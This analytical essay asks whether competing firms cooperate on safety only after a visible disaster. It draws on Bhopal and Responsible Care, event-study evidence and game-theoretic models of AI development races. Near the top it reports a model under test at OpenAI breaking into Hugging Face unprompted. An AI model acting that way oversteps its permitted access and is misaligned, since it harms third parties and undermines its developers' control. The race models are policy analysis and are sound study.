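# Do Rival Firms Cooperate on Safety Only After a Visible Disaster?

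## What the claim says and how it can be tested

Competing firms sometimes cooperate on safety. They pool accident reports, write common standards, inspect one another's plants or agree to hold back production. Scholars call much of this industry self-regulation, meaning rules that firms set and apply to themselves through a joint body. Many people believe that rivals cooperate this way only after a catastrophe. The belief is based on a few famous cases, above all Responsible Care, the safety and environmental programme that American chemical makers adopted after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in December 1984.

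As of December 2026, the claim matters to frontier AI developers, the companies building the most capable general-purpose AI models. In July, a model that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts other developers' AI models, without being told to. Hugging Face's chief executive called the episode "very weird and unprecedented" (CBS News, *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI*, 2026). By late September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a joint standards body (Stan, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, 2026).

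The computer scientist Stuart Russell says that the head of one AI company told him to expect no effective government action before a "Chernobyl-scale disaster". The executive considered this the best case, because the alternative was a bigger and perhaps irreversible disaster later. Gardels retells the conversation in *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*. The executive was talking about governments, but people often confuse that question with whether firms will bind themselves. Research on firms supports a weaker claim than "only after a disaster". In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, a 2008 analysis of the chemical industry, Barnett and King write that the sudden worsening of a shared problem is "often the catalyst" for self-regulation, which leaves open the possibility that firms cooperate without one.

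### Depth and durability

Safety cooperation is an arrangement by which competing firms try to lower the risk of harm from their products or operations. Its depth is how much the firms give up, which rises in five steps:

1. **Sharing information.** Chemtrec, a chemical industry centre dating from 1972, connects emergency crews with experts on the substance in front of them.
2. **Common standards.** From 1990 the American chemical makers' trade association required every member to take part in Responsible Care and its codes of practice.
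3. **Mutual inspection.** American nuclear operators open their plants to teams from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, a body that they fund themselves.
4. **Penalties.** Responsible Care's managers eventually disciplined some members for lax behaviour.
5. **Agreed limits on output or pace.** Fishermen at Port Lincoln, Australia, lowered their own catch limits for tuna and lobster, and their profits rose, according to Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*

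The fishermen were protecting a stock they lived off. Barnett and King cite a similar case, in which hotel owners at Niagara Falls limited development to preserve the scenery their business depended on. These cases show that competitors can agree to do less, but not whether they would do so to protect strangers.

An arrangement can also move up the steps over time, which makes its cause harder to identify. Responsible Care began with codes and no effective outside inspection. Andrew King, who co-wrote the 2008 analysis, says the industry added third-party checks and a system of discipline after he and a colleague found in 1999 that members were cutting toxic emissions more slowly than non-members. If he is right, that research did much to bring about the penalties, even though Bhopal had helped to produce the original codes.

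Cooperation is durable if it still works ten years after it began. A body that still exists but has stopped checking anything does not qualify. Depth and durability together do not show that anyone is safer, which requires separate evidence on accidents and emissions.

### Three readings of "only after a disaster"

Taken literally, the claim means that rivals never cooperate on safety unless a disaster has led them to, so a single clear case of cooperation without one would refute it. Such a case is hard to establish. Chemtrec is twelve years older than Bhopal, so Bhopal cannot explain it, but a defender of the claim can look for an earlier fire or spill, and in the chemical industry will surely find one. A fair test therefore has to define in advance which disasters count, for instance only events in the same industry, which the public blamed on that industry, within a set number of years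 before the cooperation. That period cannot be very short, because almost five years passed between the leak at Bhopal and the first elements of Responsible Care in late 1989. A three-year limit would exclude the claim's best example. A counterexample also refutes the claim only for the kind of cooperation it involves. Rivals might share information without a disaster and still refuse penalties until people have died.

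On one reading of the claim, a disaster is enough to make rivals cooperate. Few would say this outright, but anyone who expects a catastrophe to make the industry take safety seriously is assuming something close to it. The evidence against this reading would be disasters after which firms did nothing, split into camps with competing schemes, or signed an agreement too weak to change anyone's conduct. One such case would refute the strict version, that cooperation always follows. Testing the looser version, that it usually does, requires a count of successes and failures.

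A disaster may also merely hasten cooperation that would have happened anyway. This reading is the hardest to test because it depends on what would have happened without the disaster. Draft codes, committees or negotiations that predate the event would support this reading. Records of firms rejecting the same idea shortly beforehand would count against it, as would a comparable industry that had no accident and never cooperated. Individual remarks can be ambiguous. Robert Kennedy, a later head of Union Carbide, recalled that "it was Bhopal that finally put us on the path" to Responsible Care. "Finally" could mean that the industry had already been moving slowly towards it, or that nothing before Bhopal had persuaded the industry to act.

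The AI case already raises the same problem of dates. According to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*, talks on a standards body began before Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called in September for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing, so his appeal did not start them. But the breach could have merely brought the plan forward only if the idea existed before July.

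A disaster can't be necessary for cooperation that was coming anyway, so the two readings are incompatible. They also lead to opposite advice about working on an agreement before a disaster. Such work is wasted if a disaster is necessary, but if cooperation was coming anyway, it may determine how soon the agreement arrives and how good it is.

### Four triggers that tend to arrive together

A visible disaster is a sudden event that causes serious harm and that the public sees and blames on an industry. Bhopal is the clearest example. Slow harm, such as that from asbestos, does not count, however many people it kills.

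A warning shot does limited harm but shows that a much larger harm is possible. The Hugging Face breach fits this definition, and the experts in CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say* (2026) read it that way. Barnett and King draw on psychological research that helps explain why small events can have large effects. A minor incident at a nuclear waste store or a genetics laboratory may cause great alarm because people take it as a sign of what is coming, whereas a train wreck that kills many people may cause little wider alarm because people understand trains.

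The result can depend on whether an accident is classed as a disaster or a warning shot. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, which led American operators to found their inspection body, killed nobody. By the definitions above it was a warning shot, which makes it a counterexample to the necessity reading, but it would support that reading if it were classed as a disaster. The claim therefore needs testing both with disasters alone and with warning shots included.

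Regulatory threat is a credible prospect that government will impose rules if firms do not act. Reputational contagion is the loss that one firm's accident causes its rivals because the public, investors or regulators judge them together. The founding chairman of the nuclear operators' body described this by calling each licensed operator "a hostage of each other licensee".

Political pressure and industry-wide financial losses can each occur without an accident, but a serious accident usually brings both. After Bhopal, environmental groups, unions and members of Congress called for investigations of American plants, while investors sold shares in chemical companies that had nothing to do with the leak. In *Self-Regulation vs. Risky Business*, from the Tuck School of Business, King lists financial loss, tighter regulation and pressure from outside groups as one common threat.

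Share prices do not separate the triggers. Kalra, Henderson and Raines (1995), in *Contagion Effects in the Chemical Industry Following the Bhopal Disaster*, followed chemical stocks for about a month after the leak, adjusting for market-wide movements. Union Carbide was down about 32 percent after about two weeks of trading and about 26 percent at the end. Other companies that used chemicals related to the one that leaked fell by at most 2.7 percent, and the rest of the industry by at most 1.7 percent. Both groups had recovered fully by the end of the month. The contagion was small and short, and it had vanished from share prices nearly five years before Responsible Care's first codes. Executives may have feared the next accident more than they minded the losses from the last one. Barnett and King, who measured how later and smaller accidents hurt rivals' shares, believe that fear played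 a part but call themselves "agnostic" on whether the effects they measured drove firms to act.

Even a clear fall in rivals' share prices could mean either that investors expect customers and neighbours to turn against the industry or that they expect expensive new laws. Blacconiere and Patten (1994), in *Environmental Disclosures, Regulatory Costs, and Changes in Firm Value*, examined the same sell-off after Bhopal with regulation in mind and found that companies which had disclosed more about their environmental record lost less. This fits a fear of regulation if investors thought the more open companies were better prepared for new rules, but it fits a concern about reputation just as well, because openness also reassures people.

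Contagion does not always follow a disaster. *The BP Oil Spill*, an analysis of the industry's losses after a later spill, contrasts its findings with earlier research, which found that oil companies' shares rose after the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled its cargo in Alaska in 1989. Although investors reacted favourably, an executive at Amoco, a rival of Exxon, complained after the Alaskan spill that the public had painted everyone "with the same brush".

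There is also reason to discount participants' later accounts somewhat, because a catastrophe makes a better founding story than a wish to head off a bill in Congress. Chemical executives traced their cooperation to Bhopal. The Cato Institute's *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* gives a less flattering account, in which their trade association used environmental improvements to discourage new regulation, though both accounts can be true. The best evidence comes from cases with only one trigger, such as a threatened law with no accident behind it, or an accident in an industry that no legislature seemed likely to regulate. When the triggers occur together, dated documents are better evidence than memoirs.

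In AI, the breach and government pressure came close together. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that within five months of the breach, a draft White House order on oversight had stalled and three serious bills were before Congress, all of which would let the government block dangerous models. Six companies had also agreed with the White House to hire outside safety auditors by the end of December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

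### The missing cases

Historians write about disasters that produced institutions. A disaster that changed nothing leaves no institution to write about, and a safety body that formed without a disaster attracts little interest. Anyone who collects the well-known cases will therefore find that nearly all of them began with a disaster, whether or not disasters make rival firms more likely to cooperate.

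Political scientists call this selecting on the dependent variable, which means choosing cases because they have the outcome one wants to explain. Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, says it yields "only half the information needed". For example, scholars had studied five fast-growing economies (Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico), noticed that all five kept labour unions weak, and concluded that weak unions help growth. Geddes scored developing countries in general on a four-point scale of labour repression, compared the scores with growth in income per head from 1960 to 1982, and found no relationship. Governments in slow-growing countries, which the earlier studies had left out, repressed labour just as often.

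In Geddes's example, repression and growth went together among East Asian countries alone, with repression accounting statistically for 56 percent of the variation in growth. In the wider set of countries the figure was 7 percent, and more repression went with slightly lower growth. Geddes points out that choosing East Asia amounted to choosing fast growth, because the whole region grew fast. Choosing chemicals, nuclear power and offshore oil to test whether rivals cooperate only after a disaster creates a similar problem, because these industries are famous for their accidents.

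Invented numbers show how far this can mislead. Suppose that 100 industries could do serious harm to the public:

| | Rivals cooperated | Rivals did not cooperate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster | 12 | 28 | 40 |
| No disaster | 18 | 42 | 60 |

Suppose rival firms cooperated on safety in 12 of 40 industries that had a disaster and in 18 of 60 that did not. The rate is 30 percent in both groups, so disasters make no difference in this imaginary world. A reader of the standard histories, however, learns about the 12 industries where disaster led to cooperation and is only dimly aware of the 42 that had neither. In those two groups, the claim fits perfectly, because every industry with a disaster cooperated and none without one did. The claim fails once the reader also counts the 28 industries that had a disaster but did not cooperate and the 18 that cooperated without one.

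If the bottom row is instead 3 and 57, cooperation follows 30 percent of disasters but occurs in only 5 percent of the industries without one, so it is six times as likely after a disaster. The 3 industries that cooperated without a disaster show that a disaster isn't necessary, so "only after a disaster" is false even if disasters help a great deal. The 28 industries that had a disaster and didn't cooperate show that a disaster isn't sufficient either.

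Good research on how self-regulatory bodies work does not show how often a crisis leads an industry to create one. Barnett and King chose the chemical industry because it had suffered a major crisis and had created such a body in response. This suited their aim of measuring conditions before and after the body's creation. They complain that many scholars instead look at an institution, assume the problem it must have solved and call that an explanation. But because they picked an industry that had both the crisis and the institution, their study cannot be used to estimate how often the first leads to the second.

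The bottom right cell is the hardest to fill because there is no obvious list of industries where nothing went wrong and nobody cooperated. *Insights and Pitfalls*, an article on selection bias in case studies, warns that disputes of this kind often depend on the choice of comparison group and the definition of the outcome. The strict readings can be tested without that cell. Historians can test necessity by looking for cooperation without a disaster, and sufficiency by looking for a disaster without cooperation. They need the full table only to estimate how much a disaster raises the odds of cooperation.

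Survivorship bias can also distort judgments about durability. Waldner and Smith, in *Survivorship Bias in Comparative Politics*, show that even a data set of every existing country can mislead if the cause under study also affected which countries survived. The same problem can arise with safety bodies. If bodies founded after a disaster have stronger backing and last longer, any list of existing bodies will overrepresent them, even if quiet periods produced just as many. A sound count starts with all the bodies founded, including those that later failed.

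## Why rivals hold back on safety, and what a disaster changes

When a firm makes its plants safer, its rivals benefit too, because the public may blame the whole industry for one firm's accident. The firm pays the whole cost and gets only part of the benefit, so it may spend too little even when every firm would be better off if all spent more. Each would like to free ride, benefiting from the others' precautions without paying for its own. As Barnett and King recount, Mancur Olson and Garrett Hardin argued in the 1960s that voluntary rule-making bodies should never arise, since every member has a reason to break the rules. Elinor Ostrom later found people sharing fisheries, forests and groundwater who had made such bodies work. They could negotiate, observe one another and enforce the rules.

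### Five firms and one precaution

Suppose an industry has *n* firms. Each can pay *c* for a precaution that lowers the probability of an accident at its own plants by *d*. An accident costs the firm that has it *A* and costs each rival *s*, the spillover. A firm acting alone counts only its own losses, so it takes the precaution only if

*dA* > *c*.

If an agreement binds everyone, each firm also gains *ds* from the precaution of each of its *n* − 1 rivals. The agreement is worth having if

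*d*(*A* + (*n* − 1)*s*) > *c*.

Take five firms, with *A* = 100, *d* = 0.01 and *c* = 2. Alone, a firm would pay 2 to save an expected 1, so it does nothing. Whether an agreement is worthwhile depends on the spillover:

| Spillover *s* | Benefit of the agreement to each firm | Cost to each firm | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.6 | 2 | −1.4 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 2 | −0.6 |
| 25 | 2.0 | 2 | 0 |
| 40 | 2.6 | 2 | 0.6 |

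A disaster that raises the spillover from 10 to 40 therefore gives rival firms a new reason to cooperate, even if the precaution is no cheaper or more effective.

Barnett and King give reasons to expect one firm's failures to harm its rivals more after a crisis. Outsiders often can't tell careful firms from careless ones, so they treat them alike. News of contaminated spinach hurt sales of all salad products. The American government couldn't establish which companies had filled toxic waste dumps, so it charged every chemical producer a fee towards the clean-up. A crisis also makes people watch an industry more closely, so small failures then harm every firm in it more. After the September 11 attacks in 2001, minor breaches of airline security that had once gone unnoticed led to public calls for expensive new rules. Barnett and King also measured a rise in these spillovers among American chemical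 firms after their industry's crisis.

A disaster can also change what firms believe about how much the precaution cuts the risk. If they learn that it cuts the risk by 0.015 rather than 0.01, the agreement is worth 2.1 to each of them, with the spillover still at 10. If they learn that it cuts the risk by more than 0.02, each firm will pay for it without an agreement. So when every firm in an industry improves its safety after an accident, each may be acting only in its own interest, even if they appear to be cooperating.

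A firm that has reason to sign a safety agreement can still gain by breaking it. A member that secretly skips the precaution saves 2 and loses 1 through its own higher risk of an accident. Its net gain is 1 whether the spillover is 10 or 40, so the sanction must exceed 1 to deter cheating. If inspectors catch only half of the cheats, the sanction must exceed 2.

Openly refusing to join is also tempting. With a spillover of 40, a firm that stays out while the other four comply gains 1.6 at no cost, compared with 0.6 after costs if it joined them. The four still gain 0.2 each after costs, but an agreement among only three would not cover their costs. Each of the four therefore has a reason to stay, because the agreement would collapse if it left, but the fifth can keep benefiting without contributing for as long as the others tolerate it.

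### When a rival's accident is good for business

So far the spillover has been a loss, but it shrinks or turns negative if enough of the customers who leave one firm go to its competitors. When the spillover is −10, an agreement is worth less to a firm than its own precaution alone, because safer rivals have fewer accidents and so lose fewer customers to it.

After a plane crash, an airline's close competitors may pick up its passengers, but a general fear of flying may hurt every airline. Bosch, Eckard and Singal (1998), in *The Competitive Impact of Air Crashes*, looked for both effects in the share prices of other airlines, measuring how far each one's markets overlapped with those of the airline that had the crash. They found evidence of both. If close competitors gain the most customers, the firms best placed to watch a dangerous rival may have the least financial interest in making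 it safe.

The size of the accident matters as well. Ho, Qiu and Tang (2013), in *Do airlines always suffer from crashes?*, found that rivals' shares rose after crashes with few deaths and fell after large disasters. This lends some support to the popular claim, since on these figures only a large disaster gives competitors a shared loss to prevent. But the pattern may not hold in every industry. Barnett and King cite a study of product recalls by Jarrell and Peltzman in which General Motors lost more than the recalling company when Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, which suggests that spillovers can be large even when nobody dies.

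### Racing for a prize

The calculation changes again when firms are racing to be first with a product. Suppose the five firms compete for a prize of 100 and each has a 20 percent chance of winning. The precaution takes time, so a firm that adopts it alone sees its chance drop to 16 percent and loses 4 in expected winnings on top of the original cost of 2. If all five adopt it, they all slow down equally and each keeps its 20 percent chance, so the agreement is worth the same as before. But a member that cheats now raises its chance to 24 percent and gains 5 in all, so the sanction has to be five times as large as before.

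Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built the best-known model of such a race, in which teams compete to develop the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *μ* and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its project succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level and otherwise ends in a disaster, which is worth 0 to everyone. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to the others, where *e* is enmity, how much a team minds losing.

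A team that cuts its safety a little improves its chance of winning. It also adds risk in the cases where it would have won anyway, which are one in *n* when there are *n* equal teams. More teams make those cases rarer, so each team cuts more. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of *μ*/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1. With *μ* and *e* both at 1, the chance of disaster is 50 percent with two teams and 80 percent with five. Halving the enmity, *e*, lowers these figures to zero and 60 percent. Teams cut safety in this model even though a disaster hurts them all equally, which makes the spillover as large as it can be.

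Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to separate the effect of free riding from that of the contest for the prize. In the main scenario, three racing AI companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates coding to AI that outperforms top human experts, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximises their joint profits, the same stretch takes 69 months and the risk is 6 percent. Removing the contest but leaving the free riding lowers the risk to 12 percent, which is over nine tenths of the full reduction. That share depends on which force is removed first, and it averages about 65 percent over the two orders. It also depends on the inputs, since Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from another group's scenario and then set the strength of the contest so that companies would race at that speed. The model is therefore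 better evidence that the prize can outweigh free riding than of how much it does.

Gan finds that if every company must raise the share of its computing power that goes to safety from 5 to 25 percent, they respond by racing faster, and the risk falls only from 75 to 54 percent. An agreement on common safety standards therefore loses part of its effect if it doesn't also limit how fast companies race.

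The number of competitors matters in most of these models. In Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, the industry puts a larger share of its resources into speed when there are more firms. Beyond a certain number, firms keep racing towards artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across a wide range of mental tasks) even though they expect reaching it to leave them worse off. A firm that drops out would suffer from a rival's catastrophe anyway, as Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), so it may as well try to win. According to the same account, one firm's credible commitment to caution should lead its rivals to slow down too. In Gan's model, however, a small show of restraint by one company makes rivals slow down if the prize is large relative to the rest of their business, but speed up if it is small.

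### Whether fear of catastrophe slows the race

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that a bigger danger need not make competitors more careful. In the paper's model, two players decide when to deploy a technology that may ruin them both. Ruin is equally bad for a player whether it or its rival deployed, so the loss cancels out when the player compares leading with following.

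Suppose deployment costs 10 and succeeds half the time, the winner takes the whole prize, and each player loses 100 if deployment fails. Under Tan's formulas, a player afraid of coming second deploys as soon as the prize is worth more than 20, even if the loss from failure were 1,000. It should wait until the prize is worth 120 if it counts its own expected losses, and 220 if it also counts its rival's. Tan concludes that a warning shot will not slow the race unless it leads to new rules that change these payoffs, such as a large deposit that a firm forfeits by deploying without a safety certificate, or a guaranteed share of the prize for the loser. A warning shot could even speed up the race if each player thinks itself safer than its rival.

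Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. Their two firms can speed up or slow down at any time, and each can see when the other does. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and a firm that gets ahead of that research exposes both firms to a disaster that would end their profits. In one of their numerical examples, firms cannot sustain a safe pace if the hazard is below 0.5, and unconditional racing is not stable if it is above 1. Between those values, either the safe pace or racing can last. At 0.9, both firms would do better at the safe pace, but a leader that slows down against a determined racer does about 1.5 percent worse than if it had kept racing.

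The two models differ over whether holding back makes anyone safer. In Tan's model, the rival deploys regardless, so a player that waits gives up the prize and still faces ruin. Fudenberg and Koh let the rival respond, so one firm's restraint can reduce the danger to both. If they are right, a warning shot that raised firms' estimate of the hazard from 0.4 to 0.9 would make cooperation possible, but each firm would still need a reason to expect the other to slow down.

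Some writers deny that racing is the selfish choice. *Against racing to AGI (2025)* disputes the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. It argues that racing adds to the dangers and makes opponents more likely to race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race? (2026)* makes a related case that countries might accept a moratorium out of self-interest. In the game used in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment (2026)*, whether both players gain from being careful depends on the risk of disaster. Over the whole game, two careful players can expect 59 points each, while two careless players can expect 68 points each multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster. Carelessness leaves both worse off only if the risk is above about 13 percent, so players who believe it is lower have no reason to agree to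 be careful.

### What makes agreement easier

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield all worked at OpenAI when they wrote *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), which treats safety as a problem that companies could solve together. They warn that the race is an assumption, since latecomers can learn from a pioneer's mistakes and often do better. They also ask why drug companies, which have strong reasons to hurry, don't compete by cutting safety. Their most plausible answer is that regulation, liability and the market already make unsafe products expensive in older industries.

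The paper lists five conditions that favour cooperation, and each has a rough counterpart in the five-firm model. The examples below come mostly from OpenAI's summary of the paper, *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019).

| Condition | In the five-firm model | Example |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | Each firm expects the others to pay | Companies disclose what they spend on safety |
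| Shared upside | The agreement is worth much more than it costs | Early standards prevent failures and misuse |
| Low exposure | A firm that pays while others cheat loses little | A manufacturer that still used lead solder could not sell in the European Union, so it was no threat to those that had switched |
| Low advantage | A cheat gains little | A USB plug that departs from the standard fits few devices |
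| Shared downside | The spillover is large | Nuclear operators created an inspection body after Three Mile Island |

A disaster most directly affects the losses that rival firms would share. It doesn't make them trust one another, and a firm that cheats may still gain as much as before.

### Spillovers nobody has measured, accidents nobody survives

The five-firm model assumes that companies know the spillover, but in practice they have to guess. The airline studies suggest that they could be wrong even about whether it is positive or negative. Suppose the spillover was really 40 but executives believed it was 10. They would turn down an agreement worth 0.6 to each firm until a disaster corrected the mistake. In that case the disaster supplied information that a near miss or a good study might have supplied sooner. But if the disaster itself raised the spillover, earlier research could not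 have given the firms a motive to agree. Firms may be equally unsure how much a precaution helps. Askell and her colleagues point out that even AI developers have trouble measuring how risky their systems are.

The model also assumes that a firm survives to pay for its accidents. If a company worth 100 has an accident that does 1,000 of damage, it can lose only 100. It therefore compares an expected saving of 1 with a cost of 2 and skips a precaution that would have prevented an expected 10 of damage. Askell and colleagues note that, for this reason, companies may give too little weight to the worst outcomes. An accident that destroys the whole industry raises the spillover to 100, and an agreement to prevent it is worth 5 to each firm. This is the strongest motive to cooperate in any version of the example, but the firms have to act on it before the accident because none of them would survive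 it.

Finally, members have to be able to see cheating. If they can, the threat of ending the agreement may serve as the sanction. If the sums are yearly and the spillover is 40, a loyal member gains 0.6 a year and an undetected cheat gains 1.6. If firms also value next year's money at nine tenths of this year's, and discovery ends the agreement for good, cheating doesn't pay when the others find out within four years, but it does when they take five. The spillover matters more here than with a fixed fine, because it determines what members stand to lose. With a spillover of 26, the agreement is worth only 0.04 a year, and cheating pays even if the others discover it after one year. An agreement that a disaster made possible can therefore collapse as the public forgets and the spillover falls.

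Fudenberg and Koh find a similar result for AI companies, whose most advanced models may stay hidden until release. In the middle range of risk, companies can sustain a safe pace only if the delay before release is short enough, because a long delay lets a company that secretly speeds up build a lead its rival cannot erase. Fudenberg and Koh suggest outside evaluators who work inside the companies and reveal progress before release.

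More openness can also make disaster more likely. In the Armstrong model, two teams with *μ* at 2 and enmity at 1 run no risk of disaster if neither knows its own capability or its rival's. The risk is 33 percent if each knows only its own and 42 percent if each knows both, because a leader cuts corners on safety when its rival is close behind. The teams choose their safety level once and cannot react to each other, so they can use the information to compete but not to enforce an agreement.

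Even information about whether a rival has stopped can discourage a firm from stopping early. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed but doubted that anyone could enforce one. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, start from that exchange and model two firms that can each stop for good, but each suspects that the other never will. With little trust, both race until there is a disaster. With moderate trust, they may stop at once or never. Detecting a rival's stop somewhat faster can then make an early stop harder to sustain, because each firm prefers to wait for proof that the other has stopped. Stopping first becomes safe only when detection is faster still.

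## Shared reputation: chemical makers after Bhopal

On December 3, 1984, methyl isocyanate, a lethal gas, leaked from the Union Carbide plant in Bhopal. Barnett and King put the number of dead at between 3,000 and 10,000, and Cunningham (1994), in *Policing Pollution*, puts the number of injured at about 200,000. Warren Anderson, the company's chairman, said, "This is not a Carbide issue. This is an industry issue." Anderson had an obvious interest in sharing the blame, but insurers took much the same view. Some became reluctant to cover any work with chemicals, even work that posed no danger to the public. A broker said Bhopal had given insurers "an excuse to say no".

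Responsible Care is usually traced to Bhopal, but its name and its first text are older than the leak, and they came from Canada.

### The Canadian statement of 1979

In the early 1980s Dow Canada asked people what they thought of the company and sorted the answers by how far each person lived from its plants. According to *Responsible Care* (Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop, 2004), people within six kilometres had opinions about Dow itself, while people further away judged it by the industry as a whole. Most Canadians would therefore not notice how well Dow ran its own plants.

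By then the Canadian Chemical Producers' Association had a one-page Statement of Policy on Responsible Care, a non-binding document it had written in 1979. A dozen members signed it in 1983, as the extent of the contamination at Love Canal, a toxic waste site in New York State, became clearer. The association then asked the others to sign, but several balked, partly because their lawyers feared that a judge might hold the companies to the statement after an accident.

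In 1984 the association began requiring members to commit to the statement as a condition of membership. Moffet and colleagues say the deciding factors were Bhopal and an opinion poll that showed wide distrust of the industry. If Bhopal did influence the 1984 decision, the association acted within four weeks of the leak, which would have been difficult if the statement had not already been written. The detailed rules took longer. Six task forces drafted codes of practice covering activities from research to waste disposal, and a panel of twelve outsiders, including environmental and labour advocates, sent the drafts back six or seven times on average.

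The Canadian case does not clearly show cooperation without an accident. In 1976 a chemical plant at Seveso, Italy, released dioxin over the surrounding countryside, and Moffet and colleagues describe this as the first of the accidents that undermined public confidence. The popular claim could therefore still hold if Seveso prompted the 1979 statement. Love Canal does not count as a visible disaster because its harm was slow. Distrust and a foreign accident were enough for a voluntary statement, but the association did not make it compulsory until the year of Bhopal.

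### Five years to an American programme

The American association, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association and now the American Chemistry Council, moved more slowly. King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that some of the work began soon after the leak, but that members did not ratify Responsible Care until October 1989. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Overview* dates the launch to 1988.

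Several pressures built up in the meantime. In the industry's own polls, favourable opinion fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990, while unfavourable opinion rose from 40 to 58 percent. King and Lenox give only the first and last years, so the figures do not show how much of the fall came after Bhopal. In a 1990 poll that Cunningham cites, only the tobacco industry did worse. In a mid-1987 survey by the association, members named the public's poor opinion of the industry as their biggest or second-biggest problem.

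Executives also worried about the law. Nash writes in *Industry Codes of Practice* that chemical makers managed their pollution largely as they saw fit until 1970, but that after a decade of new environmental statutes many managers felt government officials were running the industry. In 1987 the Environmental Protection Agency began collecting yearly reports of toxic emissions from every sizeable plant in the Toxics Release Inventory, which let outsiders compare companies' emissions. The new register may have made a joint programme more attractive, but the evidence for this is weak. King and Lenox, who depend on the register for their data, attribute the programme to declining public opinion of the industry. And if Bhopal helped to bring about the disclosure rules, the disaster and the rules were not separate triggers for the programme.

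Chemical executives themselves described Bhopal as a turning point. Dave Buzzelli, a vice president of Dow Chemical, called it "the wake-up call" that taught careful companies they would suffer for other firms' accidents. But Dow had learned the same lesson years earlier from its polls in Canada, and Buzzelli himself had spelled it out as president of Dow there. This is a reason to treat the wake-up story with some caution, though Bhopal may have persuaded companies that had not been paying attention.

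Other industries offer a rough comparison. Nash found that only about seven of the thousands of national trade associations in the United States had environmental codes. The oil industry launched its code in 1990, the year after the Exxon Valdez spill. Forestry and paper companies adopted theirs in 1994 and 1995 without a comparable accident. Their polls had shown that about 55 percent of people thought the companies did not practise sustainable forestry, and a federal decision to protect the northern spotted owl had closed some 9 million acres to logging. Drug makers had no code and no plans for one, although a 1998 study found that side effects killed more than 100,000 Americans a year. Nash argues that this is because patients see the benefits of medicines directly, whereas few people buy anything from a chemical company.

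In this small group, public distrust predicts a code better than the number of deaths does. Seven codes are too few to settle the matter, and Nash looked mainly at industries that had codes, but the comparison fits the Canadian dates. Distrust and the fear of regulation that came with it could start cooperation without a catastrophe, and Bhopal greatly increased both. In Canada, the disaster seems to have sped up and strengthened an arrangement that was already forming. Bhopal probably mattered more in the United States, where pressure for a programme grew mostly after the leak, but American firms also had a Canadian model to copy.

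### How much one firm's accident costs another

To measure reputational contagion before and after both events, Barnett and King searched newspapers from 1980 to 2000 for fires, explosions and leaks involving 735 firms with chemical operations in the United States. They found 359 possible accidents and kept 92 after dropping mistaken matches, cases with missing details, accidents that hurt nobody, and accidents that coincided with other company news. They also left out Bhopal because it was so extreme.

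For each accident they asked how the shares of every other firm moved over the next five days. Share prices move with the market anyway, so they first estimated how closely each share had followed the market over roughly the previous 250 trading days. The abnormal return on a given day is

actual return − (*a* + *b* × market return),

where *a* and *b* come from that earlier period. Adding up the five days gives the part of the change that the market does not explain.

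An average accident, which injured three or four employees, cost the firm responsible about 1.4 percent of its share value. The effect on other firms with plants in the same line of business depended on the period:

| Period | Rivals' average loss |
|---|---|
| 1980 to Bhopal | about 0.3 percent |
| Bhopal to the end of 1989 | about 1.1 percent |
| 1990 to 2000, under Responsible Care | negligible |

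At 1.1 percent, a company worth $5 billion would lose $55 million because of a fairly small accident at another company's plant. According to Kalra and colleagues' figures, Bhopal itself had lowered the value of most of the industry by not much more than 1.1 percent, and only for a few weeks. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different firms and periods, but Bhopal's lasting effect seems to have been on how investors reacted to later accidents. A Monsanto official described the change at the time: "A minor spill becomes front page stuff".

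The estimate for the early years is the weakest because only about 4 percent of the observations date from before Bhopal, which implies a handful of accidents. Another 17 percent or so fall between Bhopal and the programme. Rivals' shares also tend to move together after an accident, so hundreds of share prices provide less evidence than hundreds of independent observations would.

The later fall in spillovers could also have had other causes, since there is no second industry for comparison. People might have been forgetting Bhopal, for example. Barnett and King added the time since the leak to their model to test this, but it had no significant effect. Comparing members of the trade association with non-members provides better evidence. Before the programme, an accident at a member hurt other firms about 0.8 percentage points more than an accident at a non-member. Under the programme this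 difference disappeared, and once they allowed for it, they found no significant fall in spillovers from accidents in general. A general loss of interest in chemical accidents should have reduced spillovers from accidents at members and non-members alike.

So the benefit depended on whether the firm that had the accident belonged to the programme. When a member's plant caught fire, the programme protected the share prices of rivals outside it as much as those of rivals inside it. Barnett and King say that members "wall in" the effects of their own accidents rather than wall out the effects of other firms' accidents.

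### Why pay for a benefit that everyone gets?

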